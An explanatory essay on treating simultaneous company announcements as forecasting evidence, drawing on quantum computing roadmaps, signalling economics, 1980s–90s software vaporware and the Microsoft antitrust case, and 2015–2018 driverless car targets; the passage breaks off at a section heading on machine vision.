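# Simultaneous company announcements as evidence of when a technology will arrive

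## What a company announcement can tell a forecaster

Companies working on the same new technology often publish similar claims or target dates within a short period. Several may report the same capability within weeks of one another, or name the same year for a first product. Forecasters, investors and governments treat such an announcement cluster as evidence of when the technology will arrive, because it looks like agreement among the people who know the technology best. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the companies claimed and why they made their claims when they did.

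In June 2025, two quantum computing companies announced targets a day apart. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are prone to errors. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit that makes fewer errors, and they call a machine fault-tolerant if it corrects errors well enough to run long calculations. On June 9, IonQ, an American manufacturer, agreed to buy the British company Oxford Ionics for $1.075 billion and said that together they would reach 80,000 logical qubits by 2030. The next day, IBM (2025) announced Starling, a fault-tolerant machine with 200 logical qubits, for 2029. Constellation Research's *IBM outlines quantum computing roadmap through 2029, fault-tolerant systems* notes that IonQ had only just announced its own plans and that quantum vendors had been laying out plans all year.

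Two competitors with different hardware gave dates a year apart, but the machines they described differ in size by a factor of 400. The close dates seem to make a large quantum computer around 2030 more likely, though the companies agreed on very little about what would exist by then. According to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Posts Strong Q2 2025 Results, Names CEO Niccolo de Masi Chairman* (2025), IonQ was also aiming for 800 logical qubits by 2027. That is four times as many as planned for Starling, and two years sooner.

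### Four kinds of statement

A single press release can contain claims of very different quality, as IonQ's does. Some of its claims concern demonstrations, which are results that already exist when a company announces them and that outsiders can, at least in principle, check. For example, Oxford Ionics held world records for the accuracy of operations on one and two qubits, and a physicist can ask for the data or try to repeat the measurement.

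Other claims are about products on sale. By the end of 2024, Oxford Ionics had sold complete quantum computers to Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre and Germany's Cyberagentur. A sale shows that the machine exists and that someone will pay for it, but not that it is useful, since a research center may buy one to find out whether it is.

The qubit counts for 2026, 2027 and 2030 are dated targets, public statements that a capability or product will exist by a given time. On the day a target is announced, an outsider can only judge whether the speaker is in a position to know, then wait to see if it is met. A roadmap, which is a published sequence of dated targets, lets outsiders start checking sooner. IBM listed a processor for each year from 2025 to 2027 leading up to Starling, each with a stated technical purpose, so observers could begin checking the company's progress four years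 before the final date. It also released two technical papers on the design, which other specialists could examine immediately.

The last kind is the aspiration, which lacks a date or a measure, and often both. Oxford Ionics' chief executive, for example, promised "transformative value for customers." No event could prove that promise false, so it should hardly change a forecast.

A dated target can become more of an aspiration than a prediction if whoever sets it also decides what counts as success. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that in October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set a goal of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research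 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published much more supporting data than most companies do, some of it unflattering, such as the finding that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Still, an outsider who wanted to score the prediction had to accept OpenAI's own definition and measurements.

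### Why companies announce together

Forecasters hope that a cluster of announcements reflects shared technical progress. When a method becomes public, every company that can use it may honestly bring its dates forward. IBM built its plan on a family of error-correcting codes that, by its account, cuts the number of extra physical qubits by about 90% compared with other leading codes. The approach had already appeared in *Nature*, where competitors could read it. If such an advance prompted a cluster, the cluster is a sign of real progress, although the forecaster might do better to study the advance itself.

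Companies may also be herding, which means copying others instead of acting on their own information. IBM cannot have written a roadmap and two technical papers overnight in reply to IonQ, but herding can also work slowly, through a general sense that a serious company ought to have a date. The gap between announcements was longer in the car industry. On July 1, 2016, BMW Group (2016) announced with Intel and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, that they would bring highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021. In August, Ford promised a driverless ride-sharing vehicle for the same year. Its chief executive said "We're not in a race to be first", but Sage and Lienert (2016), in *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021*, observed that Ford's rivals had already made inroads in both driverless cars and ride sharing. Herding can be reasonable,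 as in an information cascade, where each newcomer has good reason to follow the others and set aside what it privately knows.

IonQ also had a reason to want investors to think well of its prospects that summer. It was paying for Oxford Ionics almost entirely with its own stock, worth $1.065 billion, and the number of shares depended on their average price shortly before closing. Between $30.22 and $50.37, a higher share price meant that IonQ would hand over fewer shares. A month later the company had raised $1 billion by selling equity, which brought its cash and investments to $1.6 billion, according to The Quantum Insider. Such a motive makes an optimistic date less informative, though not necessarily false, because the company would have liked to publish one in any case.

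Finally, a company may be bluffing to keep rivals out. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analyzed firms considering a market with room for only one. Each wants to be the one that enters, but all of them lose if they enter together. Farrell showed that costless, nonbinding statements can partly settle who enters, because a firm that hears a rival announce its entry may prefer to stay out. The same logic suggests that bluffing explains a cluster of announcements less well than a lone one. If every firm announces that it is entering, none has been deterred. A cluster may therefore consist of several failed bluffs, or it may be aimed at smaller firms that have not yet made an announcement.

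These explanations can all be true at once. A company can have a real result, feel pressed by a competitor's date, need money and hope to discourage a start-up. Even if a forecaster concludes that nobody is lying, the announced dates may still be wrong. Engineers who believe in their schedule can be mistaken about it, and if every company relies on the same untested assumption, they can all be wrong together.

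### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. A company's target with a date attached is close to cheap talk. IonQ closed its release with a long notice about forward-looking statements, which ended with the sentence "IonQ does not give any assurance that it will achieve its expectations." American listed companies routinely include such notices, which reduce their legal risk if they turn out to be wrong.

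Cheap talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) explains why with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

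Most companies want outsiders to think that a product is closer than it is, but only up to a point, since customers who prepare for a machine that is years away will be angry. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation with a speaker who knows a number that the listener does not, and who would prefer the listener to act on a somewhat different one. The speaker cannot give a report that is both precise and believable, because if listeners subtract a year from every claim to correct for exaggeration, the speaker exaggerates by one year more. A report that gives only the range in which the number lies can still be believable. The speaker could exaggerate by naming the next range, but that would often be a bigger lie than the speaker wants to tell.

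A made-up example shows how little detail a company's announcement can carry. Suppose a technology is between zero and ten years away, with every wait equally likely, and the company wants outsiders to believe the wait is one year shorter than it is. It dislikes errors above and below that target equally, and outsiders know these odds and preferences. The company can say "soon" or "later". In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior, it says "soon" if the wait is under seven years and "later" if it is longer. Outsiders who hear "soon" expect a wait of 3.5 years, the midpoint of zero to seven, and those who hear "later" expect 8.5. A company exactly seven years away would like them to believe six, which is 2.5 years from either estimate, so it has no preference between the words. Any company with a shorter wait prefers "soon".

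An honest "soon" thus covers anything up to seven years. If the company wants people to expect the technology two years earlier than it does, the limit rises to nine years. At two and a half years' difference, the limit reaches ten, so every company says "soon" and the word conveys no information. This is an example of Crawford and Sobel's general result that, under their assumptions, talk is more informative when the speaker and the listener want more similar things. It gives a forecaster reason to read an exact year such as 2029 as a range, and to use a wider range when the company has more to gain from optimism.

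When a company announces a target date, it is also stating what it intends to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when it is true. Company targets often pass the first test, because a date that investors and engineers believe attracts the money and staff that make it worthwhile to continue. They tend to fail the second, because even a company that expected to miss its date would usually want to be believed. Robert Aumann argued that a listener should give no credence to a statement that passes only the first test, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that in practice such a statement still does a good deal to coordinate people.

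### Costly signals

If a company can easily make a claim it doesn't believe, a forecaster can look at what the company does. A costly signal is an action too expensive to appeal to someone who does not believe the claim. The idea goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines how an employer could learn anything from a job applicant's education.

In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½, because the latter find study easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y** units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not get *y** units if 2 − *y** is less than 1, and the more productive workers will if 2 − *y**/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y** is between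 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

An expensive action is a good signal only if a company whose claim is false would lose more by taking it. In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years, including acquisitions and partnerships, and repeated its 2029 date for Starling. It also said it would put $1 billion in cash into a new factory for quantum chips. A company that privately expected to fail would be reluctant to spend such sums, so the plan is better evidence than a date alone. But a company can revise a five-year plan, so money already spent would be better evidence still.

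IonQ's billion-dollar purchase is weaker evidence than its price suggests, because IonQ paid mostly in new shares, equal to between about 7% and 11% of its stock. Shares are a cheap way to pay if managers privately think the market overvalues their company, so such a purchase may cost least for the kind of company a forecaster wants to screen out.

Some good signals cost little money. In October 2026, IBM entered the third phase of a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which independent experts test whether a company can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer (IBM, 2026). Opening its laboratory to these experts is a modest burden for a company with a sound design, but could be disastrous for a company whose design is flawed.

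Reputation can also make an announcement more credible. Spence built his model for people who enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honesty, but a firm that publishes a roadmap every few years has a reputation to protect, and forecasters can check its record. A start-up that needs another round of funding to survive has less reason to care about its reputation years from now.

### From a statement to a probability

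A forecaster can express the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology will arrive by a certain year, and a company then announces that year as its target. The forecaster thinks the company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the technology were going to arrive by then, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, because investors and rivals give the company reasons to announce anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5.

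To update, the forecaster multiplies the odds by this ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. The same calculation is easier to see in a thousand imaginary cases:

| | Company announces | Company stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is near | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Technology is not near | 480 | 320 | 800 |
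| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Of the 660 announcements, 180 (27%) come true. Since the technology is near in 20% of all cases, an announcement raises the probability only slightly. Silence is stronger evidence in the other direction, because the technology is near in only 20 of the 340 silent cases, or about 6%. When almost every company announces a date, one that declines to do so may deserve more attention than the rest.

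The likelihood ratio depends on the kind of statement. If a certain demonstration would occur with probability 0.5 when the technology is near and 0.05 when it is not, the ratio is 10, and a forecaster who starts at 20% should move to about 71%. An aspiration that companies express about as often whether or not the technology is near has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the forecast.

The numbers 0.9 and 0.6 are guesses, and the best check on them is a base rate, meaning how often similar claims have come true in the past. In the imaginary cases, the base rate for announcements is 27%. A forecaster who starts from the record of similar announcements has already accounted for the announcement and should not also multiply by 1.5, because that would count the same evidence twice. The ratio should be applied to a starting probability that ignores the announcement, such as one based on the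 pace of technical progress.

The example covers one announcement, but a cluster contains several. A year after IBM and IonQ published their dates, Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*, reported that Amazon's cloud business and the start-up QuEra were aiming for a fault-tolerant machine within two years. In AI, the widely read forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, within five years. How much the later announcements add depends on how independent they are. If five companies each made the announcement in the example, from separate knowledge and for separate reasons, the forecaster could multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, raising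 the probability from 20% to about 65%. If four of them merely repeated the first, the probability should still be 27%.

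## Personal-computer software, 1985–1995: late products and bluffs against rivals

A forecaster who wants a base rate for company dates can start with personal-computer software, an industry that announced products constantly and often delivered them late. In October 1990, the trade paper *PC Week* reported that Microsoft's operating system DOS 5.0 would arrive as early as the first quarter of 1991. Microsoft released it in June 1991 (Levy 1996, *Vaporware*). An announcement made before anyone can buy or use the product is a preannouncement, and the time between the announced date and the delivery is its slippage. A forecaster can measure slippage from old newspapers, but it is much harder to find out whether a company believed its date when it announced it.

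### Why firms announced early

In the 1980s, buyers of an operating system needed programs to run on it, and programmers preferred to write for systems that many people already owned. A new system therefore had trouble attracting either group without the other. Judge Stanley Sporkin's *Memorandum Opinion* (1995) in the antitrust case *United States v. Microsoft* described this as the main barrier to entering the market.

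An early announcement gave programmers time to have software ready for launch day, and customers who were about to buy a competitor's product might decide to wait. There is some evidence that customers do wait. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004) reports that when IBM preannounced a disk-storage system for mainframe computers, sales at EMC, the market leader, went flat. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) cites a study by Dranove and Gandal, which found that the preannouncement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

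Announcing early was also risky because customers might stop buying the company's own current product. Osborne Computer announced its next machine too soon, lost the income from its existing ones and filed for bankruptcy.

Kohli, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that about 25% of the preannouncements in one sample responded to a competitor's announcement or product launch. A cluster of software announcements could therefore begin with one firm that had something to sell, followed by others that mainly wanted to keep their customers.

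### The word and the court case

The word vaporware dates from the early 1980s. In the usual account, a Microsoft engineer used it to describe Xenix, the company's version of the Unix operating system, when Ann Winblad, who ran the software company Open Systems, asked about its future. Esther Dyson put the word into print in 1983 in her industry newsletter, *RELease 1.0*. The word usually means an announced product that misses its release date by a long time or never appears. Some writers, including Levy in his model, reserve it for announcements that the company knows to be false.

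This difference in meaning mattered in court. In July 1994 the Justice Department sued Microsoft over its licensing contracts and filed a proposed settlement the same day. Judge Sporkin had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. The complaint did not mention vaporware, but he asked about it, and Microsoft's lawyer told him the charge was false. Gary Reback, a lawyer for anonymous competitors, then gave the court two self-evaluations by Microsoft employees. One listed "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers" among the employee's achievements. Turbo was a brand of programming tools made by Borland, a competitor. The other described a plan for "minimizing Borland's first mover advantage by preannouncing with an aggressive communications campaign."

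Microsoft accepted that the documents were genuine but called the practice legitimate competition. Its lawyer wanted to limit the word "vaporware" to products that did not exist when they were announced, and said it did not matter whether the company met its date. Microsoft's own publishing arm had defined the word more broadly in its 1991 computer dictionary, as promised software that misses its release date, usually by a long time.

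In its *Memorandum of the United States of America* (1995), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a preannouncement breaks antitrust law only if the company knows it is false and it helps the company gain, keep or use market power. Wanting to take sales from a rival is not enough, since every firm that improves its product wants that. Honest information about future products also helps buyers. The department knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement helped a company gain, keep or use market power.

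Sporkin called vaporware "deceitful on its face" and refused to approve the settlement. An appeals court reversed his decision later in 1995, according to a court brief reposted by Techrights (2008). The case never established whether Microsoft's announcements were false.

The self-evaluations are unusually direct evidence of motive, though employees who want a good review may exaggerate what they achieved. The evaluations do not show whether Microsoft believed its dates, since a company can announce an accurate date purely to hurt a competitor or a badly wrong one in good faith.

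### How late the products were

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, looked for signs of intent in the delays. They took 123 software products from a list in a trade newsletter, all announced before release between 1985 and 1995. For each product, they calculated the difference in months between the promised and actual release dates.

The average product was 3.5 months late, and about 47% were more than three months late. Only six products, or about 5%, were early. If the companies had been equally likely to err in either direction, about as many products would have been early as late.

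The researchers also compared each product's slippage with its lead time, meaning how far ahead the company had set the date. They found no relationship between the two, with a correlation of 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Honest errors might be expected to grow with lead time, because a date two years away should be harder to get right than one two months away.

Bayus, Jain and Rao concluded that some of the lateness was probably intentional and proposed a model of why a company would do it.

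### An early date as a deterrent

In their model, one firm is developing a product and a rival is deciding whether to develop a competing one. The firm knows its own development costs, but the rival does not. A firm with low costs can finish sooner and would be a tougher competitor, so the rival would rather not compete with it. An early release date therefore suggests low costs. A firm with higher costs can announce the same early date, but it will then be late and suffer a penalty, such as lost sales or credibility, so the announcement is not quite cheap talk.

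To see which firms would bluff, suppose that a firm gains $10 million if its rival stays out and loses $1 million for each month its product is late. Suppose also that a firm with low costs needs 6 months to finish, one with middling costs needs 12, and one with high costs needs 24.

| Development costs | Months needed | Penalty for announcing 6 months | Best announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | None | 6 months (accurate) |
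| Middling | 12 | $6 million | 6 months (bluff) |
| High | 24 | $18 million | 24 months (accurate) |

The low-cost firm has no need to lie, because its true release date is early enough to scare the rival away. The high-cost firm would like to scare the rival away too, but it would miss its announced date by so much that the penalty would exceed the $10 million gain. Only the firm in the middle gains by lying, because it would miss its announced date by little enough to keep the penalty below $10 million.

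The rival knows all this, so the bluff works only if enough early dates are true. Suppose the rival would lose $6 million by competing with a low-cost firm and earn $4 million by competing with any other. If low-cost and middling firms are equally common, a rival that hears "6 months" expects to lose $1 million by entering, so it stays out. If there are three middling firms for every low-cost one, it expects to earn $1.5 million and enters, so bluffing is pointless. In this example, the rival stays out only if more than 40% of the firms announcing 6 months are telling the truth. No firm would gain by announcing 12 months, because the rival would then enter.

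The model explains how a company could profit from announcing a false date even when everyone knows that some dates are false. It does not show that the software companies were bluffing.

### Lateness without lying

Honest planning can also produce many late products and few early ones. If five teams each build one part of a program, each is 80% sure of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five finish on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The company would miss its date about two times out of three, even though every team's estimate was honest and accurate. If the work goes unusually well, the company may still hold the product until the date it has planned its advertising around.

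Software projects in general often missed their targets. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American projects, of which only 16% finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature. More than 30% were canceled before they were finished. A product was likely to be late whether or not the company was bluffing, so lateness alone is almost no evidence of a bluff.

The lack of correlation between slippage and lead time does not fit the deterrence model especially well either. In the example above, if low and middling costs are equally common, firms that announce a lead time of 6 months are 3 months late on average, while those that announce 24 months are on time, so slippage should fall as lead time rises. The correlation could be near zero because bluffs and honest errors cancel out, or for another reason, such as companies announcing difficult products no earlier than easy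 ones.

The 3.5-month average may overstate the slippage of ordinary software, because products got onto the newsletter's list by nomination and people are more likely to nominate a product they already suspect will be late.

Wu and colleagues instead wrote to 1,252 people, mostly senior marketing executives, at hardware, software and telecommunications businesses, and asked each about the most recent preannouncement. Of the 113 usable answers, about 70% described a late product. The late products were 9.3 weeks late on average. Across all 113, the average delay was about six and a half weeks, less than half what Bayus, Jain and Rao found. Nomination may not explain the whole gap, because the two samples cover different industries and years, and executives may understate their own delays.

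Wu and colleagues also used the survey to analyze seven possible causes of delay together. Products were later relative to their promised dates when the company had announced them to preempt or answer a competitor, as one would expect if companies were bluffing. But delays were also longer for more innovative products, and shorter where departments coordinated well and senior managers insisted on punctuality. Coordination had the clearest statistical relationship with delay.

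Even the link with competition has an innocent explanation. A company that hurries to answer a rival may announce a product before its engineers know how long the work will take. It may also have to redesign the product to match what the rival has released. Whatever the reason, announcements made in reply to a rival's seem to deserve less trust from forecasters than those a company makes on its own schedule.

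Bayus, Jain and Rao found that delays of three months or more past the announced date were less common at larger firms, and Wu and colleagues found weak evidence of shorter delays at firms that dominated their markets. Dominant firms may have been more careful because regulators were watching them, but they also had more money and staff to finish products.

### Whether reputation keeps companies honest

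Many economists doubted that companies would lie about release dates, because doing so would damage their reputations and customers would stop believing them. Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood called deliberate falsehood "highly improbable" for this reason in 1983, when they defended IBM against the government's accusation that it had announced its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors.

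Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model shows that even a truthful preannouncement can do harm. If enough buyers wait for a new technology, it may displace the old one, leaving its existing owners with a product that few others use. The model often comes up in this debate, but it does not support claims about false announcements. Levy, like Choi and colleagues, notes that every announcement in it is true.

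Levy studied false announcements and found that a good reputation can be a reason to lie. In his model, two firms sell similar programs, each of which becomes more useful as more people own it. One firm will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5, and only that firm knows which. Customers who expect the upgrade in the next period will pay extra for the firm's current program because they want to join a network that is about to grow. A firm whose upgrade is due at date 5 can collect that premium early by promising the upgrade for date 3.

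Whether it does so depends on what buyers believe at the start:

| What buyers believe at first | Firm due at date 3 announces | Firm due at date 4 announces | Firm due at date 5 announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 3 has over a 1/2 chance, date 4 over 1/3 | 3 | 3, then 4 | 3, then 5 |
| Date 3 has over a 1/2 chance, date 4 under 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 3, then 5 |
| Date 3 has under a 1/2 chance, date 4 over 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
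| Date 3 has under a 1/2 chance, date 4 under 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Levy treats these beliefs as the firm's reputation. Both slower firms lie when buyers readily believe in an early upgrade (top row), but every firm tells the truth when buyers are skeptical (bottom row), because lying would gain it nothing. Levy describes a company that succeeds with vaporware as profiting from its reputation. Because the model leaves out honest mistakes, he advised against changing the law to punish companies whose announcements turn out to be wrong.

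Choi and colleagues reached a more hopeful result with a model in which a firm sells two products, one after the other. They objected that Bayus, Jain and Rao had assumed a penalty for lying, and they wanted to derive one from customers' behavior. In their model, the firm learns whether its first product is good or disappointing and makes a claim about it to customers, who decide whether to wait for it. Once customers see the product, they decide whether to trust what the firm says about the second. With only one product to sell, every firm would claim it was good, and customers would learn nothing from the claim.

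With two products, a firm whose first one is disappointing has to compare the sales a lie would win now with the sales it would cost later. Telling the truth pays if

δ × *b* × [θπ<sub>H</sub> + (1 − θ)π<sub>L</sub>] ≥ *a* × π<sub>L</sub>

Here *a* is the number of extra customers who would wait now if the firm lied, and *b* is the number of extra customers who would wait for the second product if it had been honest. A good product earns the firm π<sub>H</sub> per waiting customer, and a disappointing one earns π<sub>L</sub>. θ is the chance that the next product will be good, and δ is the weight the firm gives to future profits.

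Suppose a lie would win 40 customers now and honesty would win 20 later. A good product earns 3 per customer, a disappointing one earns 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Honesty is then more profitable if θ, the chance that the next product is good, is at least about 0.61. In the full model, the customer numbers *a* and *b* depend on which firms customers expect to lie. Less innovative firms lie, while more innovative firms tell the truth because they expect to have something worth selling next time, when customers' trust will be valuable.

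Choi and colleagues found that customers still benefit from preannouncements, because they can learn something from the claims even after discounting them. But they left out network effects, which mattered so much in software, and warned that a preannouncement might help an inferior technology win where those effects are strong.

The two models reach different conclusions about reputation largely because the word means something different in each. In Levy's model, a firm has a good reputation if customers expect its upgrade soon, and it can use that reputation only once. In Choi and colleagues' model, reputation is a belief about how capable the firm is, which carries over to its next product. A company whose success depends on one product is more like Levy's firm, while one with many future products is more like the honest firms in Choi and colleagues' model.

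Ofek and Ergin Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, suddenware, and trueware*, showed that a company may tell the truth even if nobody would punish it for lying. In their model, an established firm and its potential rival each have an uncertain estimate of how large the market for a new product will be. If the established firm announces a product, the rival may fear the competition, but it may also conclude that the market is worth entering.

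Whether an established firm should announce a product depends on how well it forecasts demand and how much it gains from telling customers early. If it forecasts poorly and gains little, it does best to claim to be developing the product, whether or not it is. If it forecasts well but gains little, it prefers to keep quiet even about a product it is developing, so that the rival will think the market is poor. Ofek and Ergin Turut call this suddenware. If it forecasts well and gains a great deal, it announces truthfully. Silence from a well-informed company is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is coming than it would be if every company with a product wanted to announce it.

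### What a delay costs

If investors punish late products heavily enough, companies should be reluctant to announce dates they expect to miss. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that had missed introduction dates for new products. According to Wu and colleagues, the firms' market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars, when they announced the delays.

That is a large loss, but investors would mark the shares down even if they were certain the original date was sincere, because a delay postpones sales and may reveal technical trouble. The loss is therefore not necessarily a punishment for dishonesty. It also does not prove that bluffing is unprofitable, since a company may gain more by keeping a competitor out of its market than it loses when it admits to being late. The managers who made the promise may also have left by then.

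## Driverless cars, 2015–2018: promises for 2020 and 2021

Software buyers learned within months whether a company had kept its promised date. In the 2010s, carmakers promised driverless cars, which nobody had yet sold, by dates up to seven years away, and they missed most of those dates.

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said of when the public would be able to try the technology, "You can count on one hand the number of years" (Mountain View Voice, 2012). Nissan set a target of 2020 (Nissan, 2013) and later repeated it (Nissan, 2014). But on October 2, 2015, Levin (2015) wrote in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think* that most car executives still expected a commercial driverless car to take a decade or more.

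Public targets soon became much bolder. Four days later Toyota (2015) announced automated highway driving for around 2020, and in January the Renault-Nissan Alliance (2016) published a roadmap with steps in 2016, 2018 and 2020. On July 1, BMW Group and its partners Intel and Mobileye chose 2021. Volvo chose the same year later that month, as Meier (2016) reported in *Volvo Plans to Sell Car With Self-Driving Capability by 2021*, and Ford did so in August. In September John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in the essay *Lyft Co-Founder* that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, a forecast Krisher (2016) covered in *Exec*. These last four announcements, all pointing to 2021, appeared in less than 12 weeks.

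Tesla promised a demonstration even sooner. In November 2017, General Motors (GM) also announced a target, saying it planned to launch fleets of autonomous robo-taxis by 2019 (Reuters, *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019*, Insurance Journal, 2017).

### What "self-driving" meant

These companies were describing different kinds of car. The usual classification is SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an engineering standard that ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted.

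A Level 4 system needs no human backup. If something goes wrong, it brings the car to a safe state by itself. However, it only has to work under conditions the manufacturer chooses, known as its operational design domain, such as a single city, a stretch of freeway or dry weather in daylight. A Level 5 system has no such restrictions and can drive wherever a competent person could.

Level 4 therefore covers everything from a car that can only park itself to a taxi that serves a whole city without a driver. SAE International recommends stating the conditions along with the level, and warns that no test can conclusively establish a system's level, because manufacturers assign it based on what they designed the system to do. That was still true in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), and a European glossary, FAME's *Level 4* (2025), keeps essentially the same definition.

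"Self-driving" is even vaguer. SAE International avoids the term because people use it for cars with no driver, cars whose driver is doing nothing and cars that handle any part of the driving. BMW and its partners used the SAE levels but explained them in their own way, calling Level 4 "mind off" and Level 5 "driver off", with no human driver inside. Under the SAE standard, a car with no driver can be Level 4, and Ford labelled its own driverless car Level 4. Someone comparing the two announcements could easily think BMW was promising the more advanced car.

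| Company and date | Wording | Target | Limits and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, autumn 2015 | "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license" (the project's director, about his 12-year-old son) | About 2019 | A personal goal; Google wanted carmakers as partners | Levin |
| Toyota, October 2015 | "the goal of launching products based on Highway Teammate" | Around 2020 | Highways only; the driver switches the system on | Toyota |
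| Nissan, January 2016 | "navigate city intersections and heavy urban traffic without driver intervention" | 2020 | Last of three steps; no SAE level given | Renault-Nissan Alliance |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | "the opportunity for self-driving fleets by 2021" | 2021 | Covers Levels 3 to 5 | BMW Group |
| Volvo, July 2016 | "a car that can drive fully autonomously on the highway" | 2021 | An "ambition"; Volvo was looking for technology partners | Meier |
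| Ford, August 2016 | "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" | 2021 | For ride services; no steering wheel or pedals | Ford's press release |
| Lyft, September 2016 | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | Within five years | None stated | Zimmer |
| Tesla, October 2016 | New cars would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" | Coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017 | A demonstration; the software was still to come | Tesla's announcement |
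| GM, November 2017 | "ready to deploy this technology, in large scale, in the most complex environments" | 2019 | If progress continued at the same rate; safety would decide | Insurance Journal |

Toyota and Volvo limited their promises to highways. In June 2018, Volvo was still aiming for 2021, and an executive described a Level 4 car that could carry "sleeping passengers" on certain roads (Engadget, *Volvo's new self-driving tech could let you sleep during your commute*, 2018). Only Ford, Lyft and GM clearly promised taxi services without drivers, so a forecaster interested in driverless taxis has three relevant promises. Two of these came from business partners, since Lyft was planning its network with GM.

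Google's forecasts became less precise while other companies were setting dates. In March 2016 the head of its project, Chris Urmson, said of the wait, "maybe it's three years, maybe it's thirty years", and added that the truth was a bit of both, as quoted in The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). He meant that it would depend on where people lived. His forecast didn't give a single year, but it allowed for driverless cars working in easy places long before they worked in hard ones.

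### Ford's announcement of August 2016

Ford's written promise was among the most specific, and anyone could check in 2021 whether the company had kept it. According to its press release, reprinted by Electrek in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), Ford intended to have a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service that year.

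On stage in Palo Alto, chief executive Mark Fields stated the intention as a prediction: "Ford is going to be mass-producing vehicles with full autonomy in five years" (quoted in Gritzinger, *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says*, 2016). The release also promised "high volumes", but Fields would not say how many cars that meant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ford announces plans to produce fully autonomous cars by 2021* (2016), so people could later disagree about whether a thousand cars would have been enough.

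The release also gave no cities, speeds or weather in which the car would work, although a Level 4 promise means little without them. Ford had not decided whether to have a ride-hailing partner. The analyst Alexander (2016) reported in *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future* that it had not chosen an engine either. Raj Nair, the chief technical officer, told Sage and Lienert that a lot of engineering remained and that private buyers would probably have to wait until 2025 or later.

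Ford decided to skip Level 3 and leave out the steering wheel because its engineers could not find a way to keep drivers alert enough to take over in an emergency. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, contrasted this with BMW's plan to keep the steering wheel, and quoted a consultant who said Ford was going "all in", as in Las Vegas. BMW could sell its car in 2021 even if the automation was disappointing, but Ford's would be useless until the system could do all the driving.

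The plan also reversed Ford's position of a year earlier, when, Alexander noted, the company had said it had no plans to sell pods in which people merely went along for the ride. Ken Washington, Ford's vice president of research, told Sage and Lienert that the company announced when it did because it needed to signal that it meant to win, even though key elements were still unknown: "We're saying to partners, we are the winning partner." Ford also needed engineers, since it was about to double its Palo Alto staff.

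Investors were apparently less impressed. Ford's shares fell 9 cents, or less than 1%, to $12.34 that day, and Alexander found the audience "strangely unenthusiastic". Ford may still have hoped to please investors, who may have already expected the news.

### The advance in machine vision

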